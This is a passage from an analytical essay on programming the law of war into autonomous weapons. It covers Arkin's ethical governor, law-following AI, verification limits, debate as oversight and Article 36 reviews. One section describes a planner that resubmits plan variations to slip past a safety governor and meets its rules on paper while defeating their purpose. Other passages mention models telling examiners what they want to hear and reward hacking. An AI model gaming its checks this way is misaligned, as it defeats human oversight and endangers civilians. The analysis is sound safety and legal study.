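| 3 and 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team invented these values for the prototype and said so.

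### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

In one demonstration, a simulated drone carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs finds a small enemy convoy inside its permitted attack zone. A hospital lies to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The convoy has a military necessity rating of 2, and the planner proposes an attack.

The drone's certainty about the convoy is high enough, no prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the drone has an obligation to attack convoys. The program tries the bomb first because, by the team's hypothetical figures, it has a 90% chance of destroying such a convoy, compared with 20% for a Hellfire and 2% for the chain gun. Some release positions are prohibited because the blast would reach the hospital. At others, the blast would damage the apartments, which is too much harm for a target at level 2. The program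 eventually finds a position that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It treats that harm as low, which the table permits at level 2, so the drone is allowed to attack.

The people who built the prototype decided beforehand how much harm counts as low and how much a level 2 target could justify. The program only applied those decisions, and a lawyer might or might not agree with the result.

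Another demonstration recreated an incident from 2006, when the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated planner proposed attacking fighters in a cemetery. The governor counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack.

### The operator's signature

Arkin added a "responsibility advisor" so that it would be clear who was responsible for each mission. Before the drone takes off, the operator logs in, and a server checks their authority and the date of their training. The operator picks a mission that a commander has already approved, then accepts its obligations one at a time, illustrated with case studies from the news. The software also shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

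The operator can also override the governor. One person can stop a strike without explanation, but forcing a strike that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, who must first read and acknowledge each rule they are about to break. The system then notifies military lawyers and "International Authorities". Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out the option to force a strike, so that the robot could err only by not firing.

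They combined the two kinds with an "exclusive or", a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so the override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the operator uses the override to stop an approved strike, then an ambulance arrives and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still set, the formula reverses the refusal and allows the weapon to fire. The two-person procedure ought to catch this, but the formula does not. The fix is easy, since a stop command should always take precedence. But this error arose from one logical operator in a four-row table, and translating the Geneva Conventions would take far more code.

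An experimenter tested the advisor by playing an inexperienced user, and confirmed that the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in two scenarios. Arkin and colleagues did not yet know whether people who used it obeyed the law any better than people who did not.

### What the simulations assumed

In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) says the project met all its goals. The demonstrations, run in the laboratory's own simulation software, MissionLab, showed that the program's logic worked, but not that a drone could label targets correctly. For example, the program would not bomb a site labeled "cemetery", but it needed to be given that label. Arkin's team called accurate target identification a major assumption, and expected better sensors and more sources of intelligence to make it true eventually.

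Suppose the brigade's system proposed the furniture workshop as a target to a governor of this kind. The label would be "command post", and the certainty would be 0.98, taken from the system's record. If the mission included an obligation to attack command posts and the table classed two deaths as low, the governor would approve the strike. It would approve it even if the building were only a workshop, because it cannot check the label. The certainty figure could also be badly wrong, since the system's overall record is weak evidence of how accurate it is when it recommends strikes in a town.

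### Words that resist code

A specification states required behaviour exactly enough for someone to check a program or a proof against it. Arkin's definition of ethical action, as Briggs quotes it, needs a very ambitious specification, because the constraints must cover the laws of war and the rules of engagement in every discernible situation the robot might meet. Three words in the law make such a specification especially difficult to write.

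An engineer can write a test for a uniform or a rifle, but civilians' legal protection depends on what they are doing. They lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it afterwards. A farmer carrying shells to a mortar crew is a lawful target while he carries them, and lawyers disagree about whether he still is on the walk home. A fighter who surrenders gains protection even if his rifle is still at his feet. The governor's code has a branch for wounded and surrendering fighters, which instructs friendly forces to take them prisoner, but another part of the robot must first recognise the surrender.

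Article 57's requirement to take "feasible" precautions is hard to program because nobody can list everything a resourceful commander might do. Arkin's governor searches through weapons and release positions, and its design lets the robot seek a better look at a doubtful target. Article 57 also covers warning people in nearby apartments and choosing another target that would serve the same military purpose. A commander might also wait for a passing taxi to leave. Programmers could add these options, but the duty would still extend to anything else practicable in the circumstances. A filter also can't carry out a duty to act. It can block a strike made without warning, but the planner has to include the warning in its plan.

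"Excessive" is hard to program because the law attaches no number to it. In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller, a US Marine officer, argues that a weapon's ability to comply with the law depends partly on whether people can express its goals numerically. A machine could work with "do not kill more than five civilians", he suggests, provided it can recognise civilians. It could not work with "do the right thing", and any number substituted for that goal is only a proxy. Most officers would condemn bombing an orphanage to kill one soldier on the roof, while an army that refused every attack that might kill a civilian would lose. People disagree about the cases in between. Schuller thinks an objective standard is possible in principle and that the difficulty is agreeing where to draw the line, but whoever fills in the table has to choose where to draw it.

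For a target of the highest necessity, the last row of Arkin's table permits "high" collateral damage. The table has no category above high, so this row sets no limit, even though the proportionality rule makes no exception for important targets. The values were placeholders, but a real table would need a ceiling in that row.

Schuller's favourable example is an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. The legal standards are easier to meet under the sea because few civilians are there. Rules in code are most reliable in such places, where the fewest people need the law's protection.

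### A planner that searches for approval

When Arkin's governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule the attack broke, and the planner can try again. These reports are useful to a human staff, but a planner more capable than Arkin's crude one could generate thousands of plans and use the refusals to find gaps in the governor's rules.

Suppose the governor wrongly approves one unlawful plan in 1,000. If the planner submits a single unlawful plan, the chance of approval is 0.1%. If it submits 2,000 variations and the governor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

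1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

The planner needs no hostile intent for this. It only has to receive credit for destroying targets and be free to keep trying.

The planner can also satisfy the written rules while defeating their purpose. Suppose "low" harm means at most two civilian deaths. The table forbids one strike on a level 2 target that would kill twenty people, but it permits ten strikes that would kill two each. The governor also examines only actions that its programmers have classed as lethal. Shutting down a town's water pumps fires no weapon, so the governor would never check that plan. And if the planner steers the drone's camera, it affects which civilians are counted in the harm estimate. Programmers can close each of these loopholes once they have thought of it, but a planner with better judgment than theirs is likely to find others.

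Arkin's design includes a partial defence, an "ethical adaptor" that keeps a guilt score. Civilian deaths add to the score, and once it passes a maximum, P_l-ethical becomes the empty set and the robot can no longer use lethal force. This would eventually stop the series of small strikes, but only after people have died and only if the robot counts them correctly. The design also makes guilt build up more slowly on missions of high military necessity. Arkin and colleagues kept opaque machine learning out of all the ethical components, so that people could read every rule, and allowed changes to the rules only between missions. These restrictions protect the governor from learning something bad, but they don't stop a planner from learning the governor's weaknesses.

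### The comparison with soldiers

Arkin hypothesized that a robot could behave better than soldiers do, though he never claimed it would behave perfectly. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* supports this hypothesis with a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought that troops should treat all of them as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a team member's unethical behaviour.

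Arkin thinks robots would have advantages over human soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. It feels no anger or fear. It could combine information from more sources than a person can, and report abuses by the soldiers around it. It also need not share the human habit of bending new evidence to fit expectations, which he thinks contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

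The survey is good evidence that angry, exhausted people break the rules, and a machine without anger would remove that cause. But the 10% figure covers kicking people and needlessly damaging property, and does not measure how often troops killed unlawfully. It also gives no evidence that a drone can tell a farmer from a fighter, which the whole design assumes. A third of the Marines did not agree that their sergeants and officers had made it clear they should not mistreat civilians. This weakens Arkin's case, because officers like that would also be writing the robot's obligations. A soldier may resist an order to treat every man in a village as a combatant, but a governor will apply that definition everywhere if its rules contain it.

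Arkin's own survey also suggests that robots that behave more ethically than soldiers might still not satisfy people, since 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The respondents were mostly American or Western European men in their twenties and thirties, so the figure is a poor guide to world opinion. Arkin concedes most of the technical objections. His list of "daunting problems remaining" includes turning treaties into rules a machine can use and telling combatants from noncombatants. He calls his first steps "very preliminary".

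### Training agents to obey the law

Arkin's team had to write out every rule because the programs of the time could not read legal text. Language models can read the Protocol and apply it to situations no programmer foresaw, so developers could instead train a system to respect the law itself.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. It concerns agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and so could do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them. A companion article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), argues that governments should verify that agents are designed this way before giving them any official power, and that agents should obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. Arkin and colleagues had reached the same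 view about weapons in 2009. They answered "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether a lethal robot may refuse an unethical order, and 59% of Arkin's survey respondents agreed.

O'Keefe and colleagues would also let the law place duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of the proposal's legal and technical sides, finds a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. Imposing such duties would be a large change to the law of war, and it is unnecessary for the practical aim, because a developer can train a weapon to act as though the Protocol bound it while the legal duty stays with the commander.

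The developer would still have to decide which law to teach. In an earlier online essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe defined law-following AI as AI that complies with a chosen set of human rules, and did not argue that AI should follow all laws. Governments that already disagree about oil terminals would choose different rules. A commenter on the essay objected that if a law is obviously good, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This objection is weak in wartime, because the AI would be following the commander's preferences, and the law of war exists to restrain commanders.

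Unlike the governor, an agent that understood the purpose of proportionality could recognise that ten small strikes amount to one large one, and that stopping the water pumps harms civilians. But developers would have to teach it what counts as "excessive" through examples judged by lawyers, who disagree. Training would blend their opinions into a standard that nobody could state as a rule. An agent good at legal reasoning could also write a persuasive justification for a strike it favoured on other grounds, as human lawyers sometimes do. An examiner who sees only its answers can't easily tell whether it respects the law or has learned to say what examiners want to hear. Researchers have begun to test how language models handle targeting decisions, with mixed results.

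Research on law-following AI is still at an early stage, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their article "only a first step". More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the idea, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports their discussions without claiming a consensus.

### Legal instruments for a mission plan

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) returns to a check outside the agent's own reasoning. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is mainly for businesses and governments, though the paper's definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. AULA would register each AI system to an identified legal person and attach "smart legal instruments" to the system. These are legal documents written both in ordinary language and as clauses a program can evaluate.

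Before the agent acts, a component called the legal interlock evaluates the clauses. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a central service if the clause depends on information the interlock doesn't hold. In Blycha and colleagues' example, an agent authorized to spend up to 50,000 Australian dollars tries to make a purchase for 12,000, and the interlock allows it.

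For military use, they propose to treat the mission plan as one of these instruments, with an "Accountable Officer" in the chain of command. A plan for the convoy patrol might specify the attack zone, the hours, the permitted types of target and the location of the hospital. If the drone lost radio contact, the interlock would keep using its last copy of the rules until they expired, then narrow or end the drone's authority. This is a sensible way to handle a munition that nobody can call back. The interlock would also record each decision and under whose authority it was made, which would give investigators much more evidence than they usually get.

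They would get proof only that the program had applied its rules to its recorded inputs. If the input wrongly called the furniture workshop a "command post", the record would still look perfect. AULA also doesn't make "excessive" any more exact. A spending limit is a number, but a clause on proportionality would have to go to a person or to what Blycha and colleagues call a semantic evaluator, which interprets meaning. An evaluator capable of the task might be as opaque as the system it was checking, and the person would be the brigade commander, who would have two hours to decide.

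Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their architecture, along with the drafting of the instruments, dependence on the framework, and participants outside it. They leave a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation as open questions. All of these matter more in war than in commerce. A company can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but an army can't refuse to deal with an enemy, who will try to jam the drone's signals and feed it false data. Two companies have filed provisional patent applications on the architecture, one under a title that mentions defence.

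### Rules outside, judgment inside

An external filter is much easier to inspect than a trained model. If a governor's rules depend on 20 true-or-false statements, an ordinary computer can check all 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible combinations and list every one that permits a strike. A lawyer could review the rules in an afternoon, and for larger sets of rules, mathematicians can sometimes prove that a program obeys its specification. These methods cannot establish whether the 20 statements are true of the area where a strike is being considered.

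Nobody can list every situation a trained model might face, so examiners have to sample. If a model makes no unlawful recommendations in 3,000 independent tests, they can be 95% confident that its true rate of unlawful recommendations is below about one in 1,000. The figure holds only if the model behaves in the field as it did in the tests. It also holds only for situations like those tested, and the enemy will work hard to create different ones.

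A weapon could combine a planner trained to respect the law with a simple filter in front of the weapon for limits that people can state exactly, such as a list of hospitals, a boundary or an expiry time. A person would still judge proportionality, because neither method offers a way to show that the machine has judged it correctly. The combination offers less protection than it seems to if both parts use the same information. In Arkin's design, the planner and the governor rely on the same perception system, although the governor can also take in outside intelligence. The governor therefore checks whether the planner has followed the rules, but rarely whether it has the facts right. An independent camera and an up-to-date map of protected sites, both outside the planner's control, would probably save more civilians than additional legal rules.

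## What can and cannot be proved about a system cleverer than its checkers

Extra cameras and up-to-date maps reduce the chance of a wrongful strike, but before fielding a planner that nobody fully understands, an army would like proof that it will never attack an unlawful target. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that one kind of guarantee about programs is impossible. Some writers on AI overextend this sound result when they conclude that nobody can ever certify a very capable system as safe.

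### A checker for every program

Suppose an engineer claims to have written a perfect checker. It takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and answers "yes" if the program would ever attack an unlawful target and "no" if it would not. Now take any computation T with any input I, cut off from all weapons, and write a program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Bomb a hospital.

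The program reaches step 2 only if T finishes. The checker would therefore answer "yes" exactly when T finishes on I, and the engineer could use it to find out whether any given computation will finish. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

The proof starts by supposing that a program H can always tell whether a given program finishes on a given input. We could then write a program Q that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program would finish when fed its own text, and does the opposite. If H answers "finishes", Q loops forever, and if H answers "runs forever", Q stops. When Q is fed its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong. H therefore can't exist, and neither can the perfect checker.

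Even a simple T can make the checker's job very hard. Suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops only if it finds one. To clear the two-step program, the checker would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same limit applies to much more than bombing hospitals. Rice's theorem says that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether what a program computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof uses the same argument, with some other behaviour in place of the bombing. The theorem applies only to behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that anyone can decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states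 by counting them.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. Their version of the two-step program, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. They grant the checker a perfect definition of harm, so their result doesn't depend on vagueness in the law. To extend the result from all programs to one superintelligent machine, they assume that the machine could run any program and that its input is the state of the world. Checking that machine would then mean checking every program, so they conclude that total containment is impossible.

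### Why one weapon may still be provable

The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained depends mostly on the assumption that the system could run any program. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. In the same way, engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed to make such proofs possible, and they could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

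Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say that formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, and that a machine meant to solve epidemics or climate change could not work under such restrictions. The second claim may be true, but it is a judgment about what people will want from the machine, and no theorem supports it. A weapon has a much narrower job, so an army can accept restrictions that would make a machine useless against epidemics.

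Another way around the theorem, more important in practice, is to let the checker answer "can't tell". The theorem rules out a checker that must answer "yes" or "no" correctly for every program, but a checker that may also answer "can't tell" is possible, and an army could refuse to field anything it doesn't clear. Gumbau Mezquita describes the choice as a trilemma among soundness (never clearing a dangerous system), completeness (clearing every safe one) and tractability (finishing in reasonable time). For weapons, completeness is the one to give up. The army would reject some safe systems, which is a military disadvantage but not a legal problem.

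A deadline also helps, because a program that must answer within ten minutes always halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make halting a design requirement. They accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy a chosen standard, but argue that engineers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. Even a program that always halts can have too many possible inputs to test. A single black-and-white camera frame with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits, so a proof has to use the program's structure instead of testing every input.

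Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues that a proof about one finite system doesn't cover what the system becomes after it rewrites itself. Rice's theorem, applied to changes in programs, implies that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification. An army can freeze the software and repeat the proof after every update, much as Arkin allowed his rules to change only between missions, but then the weapon can't learn during a battle while the enemy can.

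He also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would be one too and need its own supervisor. This argument is less convincing, because if the first system has to supply a proof with its plan, the supervisor only has to check the proof, and a program can do that without being intelligent.

For systems that nobody can prove safe, Alfonseca and colleagues say that a checker can at best have an error rate that is as small as one likes but never zero. The law of war has never required certainty of commanders, so a nonzero error rate is not damning in itself. In the 2016 preprint of their paper, they observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to the transmission of missile launch codes, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that this practical confidence would extend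 to a superintelligence, and they are right, because it comes from decades of uneventful phone use, which is evidence only about phones.

### What Fisher and Dennis proved

The computer scientists Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis have spent years proving properties of autonomous machines. Their method relies on a design that separates the "rational agent", which makes high-level decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans, from the control system, which handles steering and motors. They then apply a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of the agent, to the agent alone.

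Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, are careful about what this can establish. Write □ for "at every future moment" and B for "the agent believes". An ideal safety proof would establish

□ ¬bad

which means that nothing bad ever happens. They prove statements of a weaker form:

□ B ¬bad

Here the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. They argue that the crucial thing to verify is that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe.

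One of their examples is a robot searching a three-by-three grid for a person trapped under rubble. The model checker fed the robot every combination of sightings and non-sightings. They proved that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. They also proved that if it never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares. To prove that the robot will actually find the person, they had to assume that the sensors are right, the motors work and the person stays in the same square.

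Work on unmanned aircraft went further. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues formalised 23 properties drawn from the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow, and from interviews about good airmanship. In a model that included distances and speeds, they proved that the aircraft would always stay at least 500 feet from an intruding plane. The method may be most useful for finding errors. The model checker showed that an earlier version of the software broke one of the requirements, and the researchers traced the error and fixed it.

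In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues tried to verify the ethical behaviour of a civilian drone. They gave it a ranked list of harms for emergencies in which every ordinary plan has failed. In one example, its brakes fail on a runway. Going straight on may hit an aircraft with people aboard, and turning right may hit a member of the airport staff, so the drone turns left, though this may damage the drone and the runway lights. For another emergency, in which an aircraft approaches head-on, they proved that the drone chooses a plan that risks a given harm only if every untried plan risks something as bad or worse. Each proof covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

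Choosing the least bad option makes sense for a drone without brakes, which has to hit something. A weapon would need a different rule, because it can nearly always hold fire, and the ban on attacking civilians still applies when the other targets are worse.

In the runway example, the text gives a collision with the manned aircraft rank 4, the most serious, and damage to the drone rank 1. The printed code listing reverses these numbers. This is probably a mistake in an abridged listing, since the drone in the example correctly turns left. But under the paper's definition of the ranks, the printed numbers would send the drone straight into the manned aircraft, and a proof that it always follows its ranking would still succeed.

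In the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) say that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved. Most verification needs a specification, often of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system guarantees this". Systems built from explicit rules are often easier to verify, while systems that learn from data usually cope better with large problems. A superhuman planner would almost certainly be a learned system, so proving things about it would probably be harder. In the report's case study of a robot arm for catching space debris, tests on real equipment exposed limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

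Proofs are still worth having for a simple filter in front of the weapon. A proof that the filter enforces its boundary and expiry time holds however clever the planner is, provided the planner can't bypass the filter or alter the clock or the position signal. A proof could also show that the system never recommends a strike unless it believes (the B in the formula) that the building is a military objective. The system did believe this about the furniture workshop, so such a proof would not have ruled out recommending that strike.

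### Proofs nobody has to understand

Mathematicians now routinely accept help from systems that outthink them. Park (2026) describes one case in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on why the United States needs mathematicians. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements of points that exceed the limit. The same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and explained it in terms their colleagues could follow.

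Those nine had to understand the proof before they could vouch for it. Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it, makes that unnecessary. A small program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel doesn't need to be clever, and it doesn't matter whether the proof's author was honest, lucky or far more intelligent than its readers. A reader who can't follow the argument still has good reason to believe the theorem. An army would like the same kind of assurance about a superhuman targeting system.

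People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Park describes two attempts to translate the Erdős disproof into Lean. One team gave the job to an automated system. Lean's libraries lacked the necessary background theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation by listing the two deepest results it relied on as unproven assumptions. The second approach is honest because anyone can read the list and decide whether to accept it.

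Park proposes that AI systems doing consequential reasoning should state, in a form a machine can check, the claims their decisions depend on. He concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Both problems arise in military targeting.

### What a proof about a strike would lack

A system could easily give the brigade a formal proof about the workshop. The proof might show that if the building is a command post, no more than two civilians are next door, and the brigade's limit for a command post is two civilian deaths, then the strike is within the limit. The kernel would accept this instantly, but the commander would learn nothing new, because the proof only assumes the facts about the building and the civilians.

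The statement is exact only because someone replaced the law with a limit of two. Arkin's attempt to program the Protocol showed that its wording doesn't translate into conditions a program can test. Dennis and Fisher (2024) raise a similar problem for machine ethics in general, asking what properties to prove when some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They argue that collecting the values of the people affected is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct.

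The first two premises are claims about a building on a particular evening. Mathematicians choose their axioms, but the brigade has to find out who is in the workshop from drone footage and radio traffic. Uncertainty also builds up along a chain of valid reasoning. If a conclusion needs six independent observations and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

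Even if the logic were perfect, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one premise is false. An honest report of this figure from the system would be useful, but the system couldn't lower the chance by proving anything.

Reliable answers are often missing even after a strike. The strike may destroy the evidence of what the building was, and the side that bombed it often can't visit the site. If the army's assessors count every dead man of fighting age as a fighter, a system scored against their reports will learn to classify such men as fighters, and its measured accuracy could be excellent even when the reports are wrong.

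There is no agreed measure of "excessive" that could replace the third premise. A government could adopt a numerical limit and demand proofs that its weapons stay within it. Other governments could check those proofs if they had access to the software, which would be better than trusting a general's word. But such a proof would not make the limit lawful.

### Two systems argue and a weaker judge decides

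Where proof is impossible, researchers have looked for ways to help people judge claims they couldn't evaluate alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one system argues that the workshop is a headquarters because of radio signals, and its opponent replies that the signals came from the school across the road. The judge then only has to check where the signals came from, rather than reconstruct the whole analysis.

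A dishonest debater may be able to counter this with an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that the opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step to show the judge. Theorists have designed more elaborate versions of debate to deal with such arguments.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, and it worked best when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In the best-known experiment of this kind, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, human judges answered 88% of questions about stories they had not seen correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Some of that gain came from the debaters quoting the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that when judges could see everything themselves, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer directly.

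In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, under the main instructions, the judge scored 14 to 16 percentage points higher than with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. The other two pairings showed no significant difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims itself instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but these conditions are plausible. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening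 statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

Where the critic helped, judges' rate of endorsing incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. If the same held for targeting, debate would reduce wrongful strikes without sparing many more lawful targets, a better result than the brigade got by requiring the commander and the system to agree.

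*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, which had 507 participants across its experiments. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers also ran similar debates with AI judges, and the table gives results for AI judges that had not been assigned a belief beforehand.

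| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B (a small open model), debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people, but consultancy, in which they listened to a single persuasive expert, did not. That should worry any brigade whose system explains its own recommendations, because that is also consultancy. But 57.6% is not far above chance, and even the weighted votes were wrong about a third of the time. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments were made with that much confidence. A trained officer judging familiar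 evidence might do much better than people recruited online to judge unfamiliar science, but nobody has published a test of that.

The results for AI judges count against using a second machine to judge when people are too slow. Adding more machines did not reliably help either. In panels of three copies of the same model, outvoted judges gave up their answer in 26% of cases when it was right and corrected it in 18% of cases when it was wrong. In panels of different models, outvoted judges were more likely to correct a wrong answer than to give up a right one.

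Developers can also train a model through debate, rewarding it for convincing a judge while an opponent tries to expose it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that this reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to please its judge without doing the task properly, and that the benefit emerges over the course of training. Another 2026 experiment, cited by Carro and colleagues, found that debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in ability between overseer and overseen. Every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, so these methods are likely to be less reliable for superhuman systems.

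### Debate under a deadline

The commander with two hours to decide about the workshop has time for a debate, since six turns of 100 words take about two and a half minutes to read. A command handling a thousand targets a day would need about 42 hours to read each day's debates, not counting the time to check their claims. A large staff could divide the work, and replacing the full debate with a single critique, which produced most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, would shorten it.

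The claims are harder to check than in the programming experiments, where a judge can work through a counterexample, because the commander can't look inside the workshop. Both debaters also reason from the same sensor data. If an enemy has planted false radio signals and neither system suspects it, both will argue from false evidence, however skilfully. Two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. No experiment can show that debate leads judges to the truth about whether two deaths are excessive, because there is no established correct answer to check their verdicts against.

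Secrecy is another difficulty. The published experiments used questions with known answers and judges whose performance anyone could examine. An army would run its debates on classified evidence, often without learning who was right, and might not notice if its officers had come to favour the more fluent debater. Debate would be most useful to the commander as a way to find out what to check. If the critic argues that the radio signals came from the school, she can send the second drone there before she decides.

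## Weapons reviews, and systems that suspect they are being tested

A government should examine targeting software and decide whether soldiers may use it before any commander relies on it in combat. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this examination, known as a weapons review. It is one of the few rules in the law of war that also apply in peacetime.

### What reviewers decide

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". As Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, a state must not use a weapon that would always be unlawful. If a weapon would be unlawful only in some circumstances, the state must attach conditions to its use.

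Reviewers usually begin by checking whether a treaty bans the weapon, as treaties do for poison gas and blinding lasers. They then consider whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military objective. For a rifle bullet, these questions have stable answers. Technicians can fire the bullet into blocks of gelatin, measure the damage, and expect much the same damage in any war.

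The Protocol lets each state decide who conducts its reviews. Some states have standing committees, but an ad hoc group, a single official, or even a commander in the field with a legal adviser's help can conduct one. Buchan doubts that a commander could do this for complex AI. Reviewers must understand the training process and the test results well enough to judge them, though they don't have to be engineers.

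Few states are known to do any of this. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sent governments a questionnaire about their review procedures, and its compendium, SIPRI (2017), describes those of nine countries: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. Two countries that do, the United States and Israel, have not joined the Protocol, so only about one in ten of the 175 states that Article 36 binds is known to comply. Others may conduct reviews without saying so.

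The United States conducts weapons reviews as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires them. Israel calls reviews the best way to keep unlawful weapons out of use, but has not accepted a customary duty to conduct them. Buchan argues that the older obligation to "respect and to ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions requires every state to examine a weapon before fielding it. This is persuasive, since a government can hardly ensure that its weapons are lawful without examining them. But that obligation applies only immediately before fielding, whereas Article 36 also applies during development, when engineers can still fix faults cheaply.

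Armies usually conduct weapons reviews in secret and classify the results. SIPRI's compendium describes only procedures, so an outsider can learn how Norway conducts a review but not what Norway concluded about a particular missile. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices, but that would not show whether a reviewer had approved a dangerous system.

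### Software that only recommends

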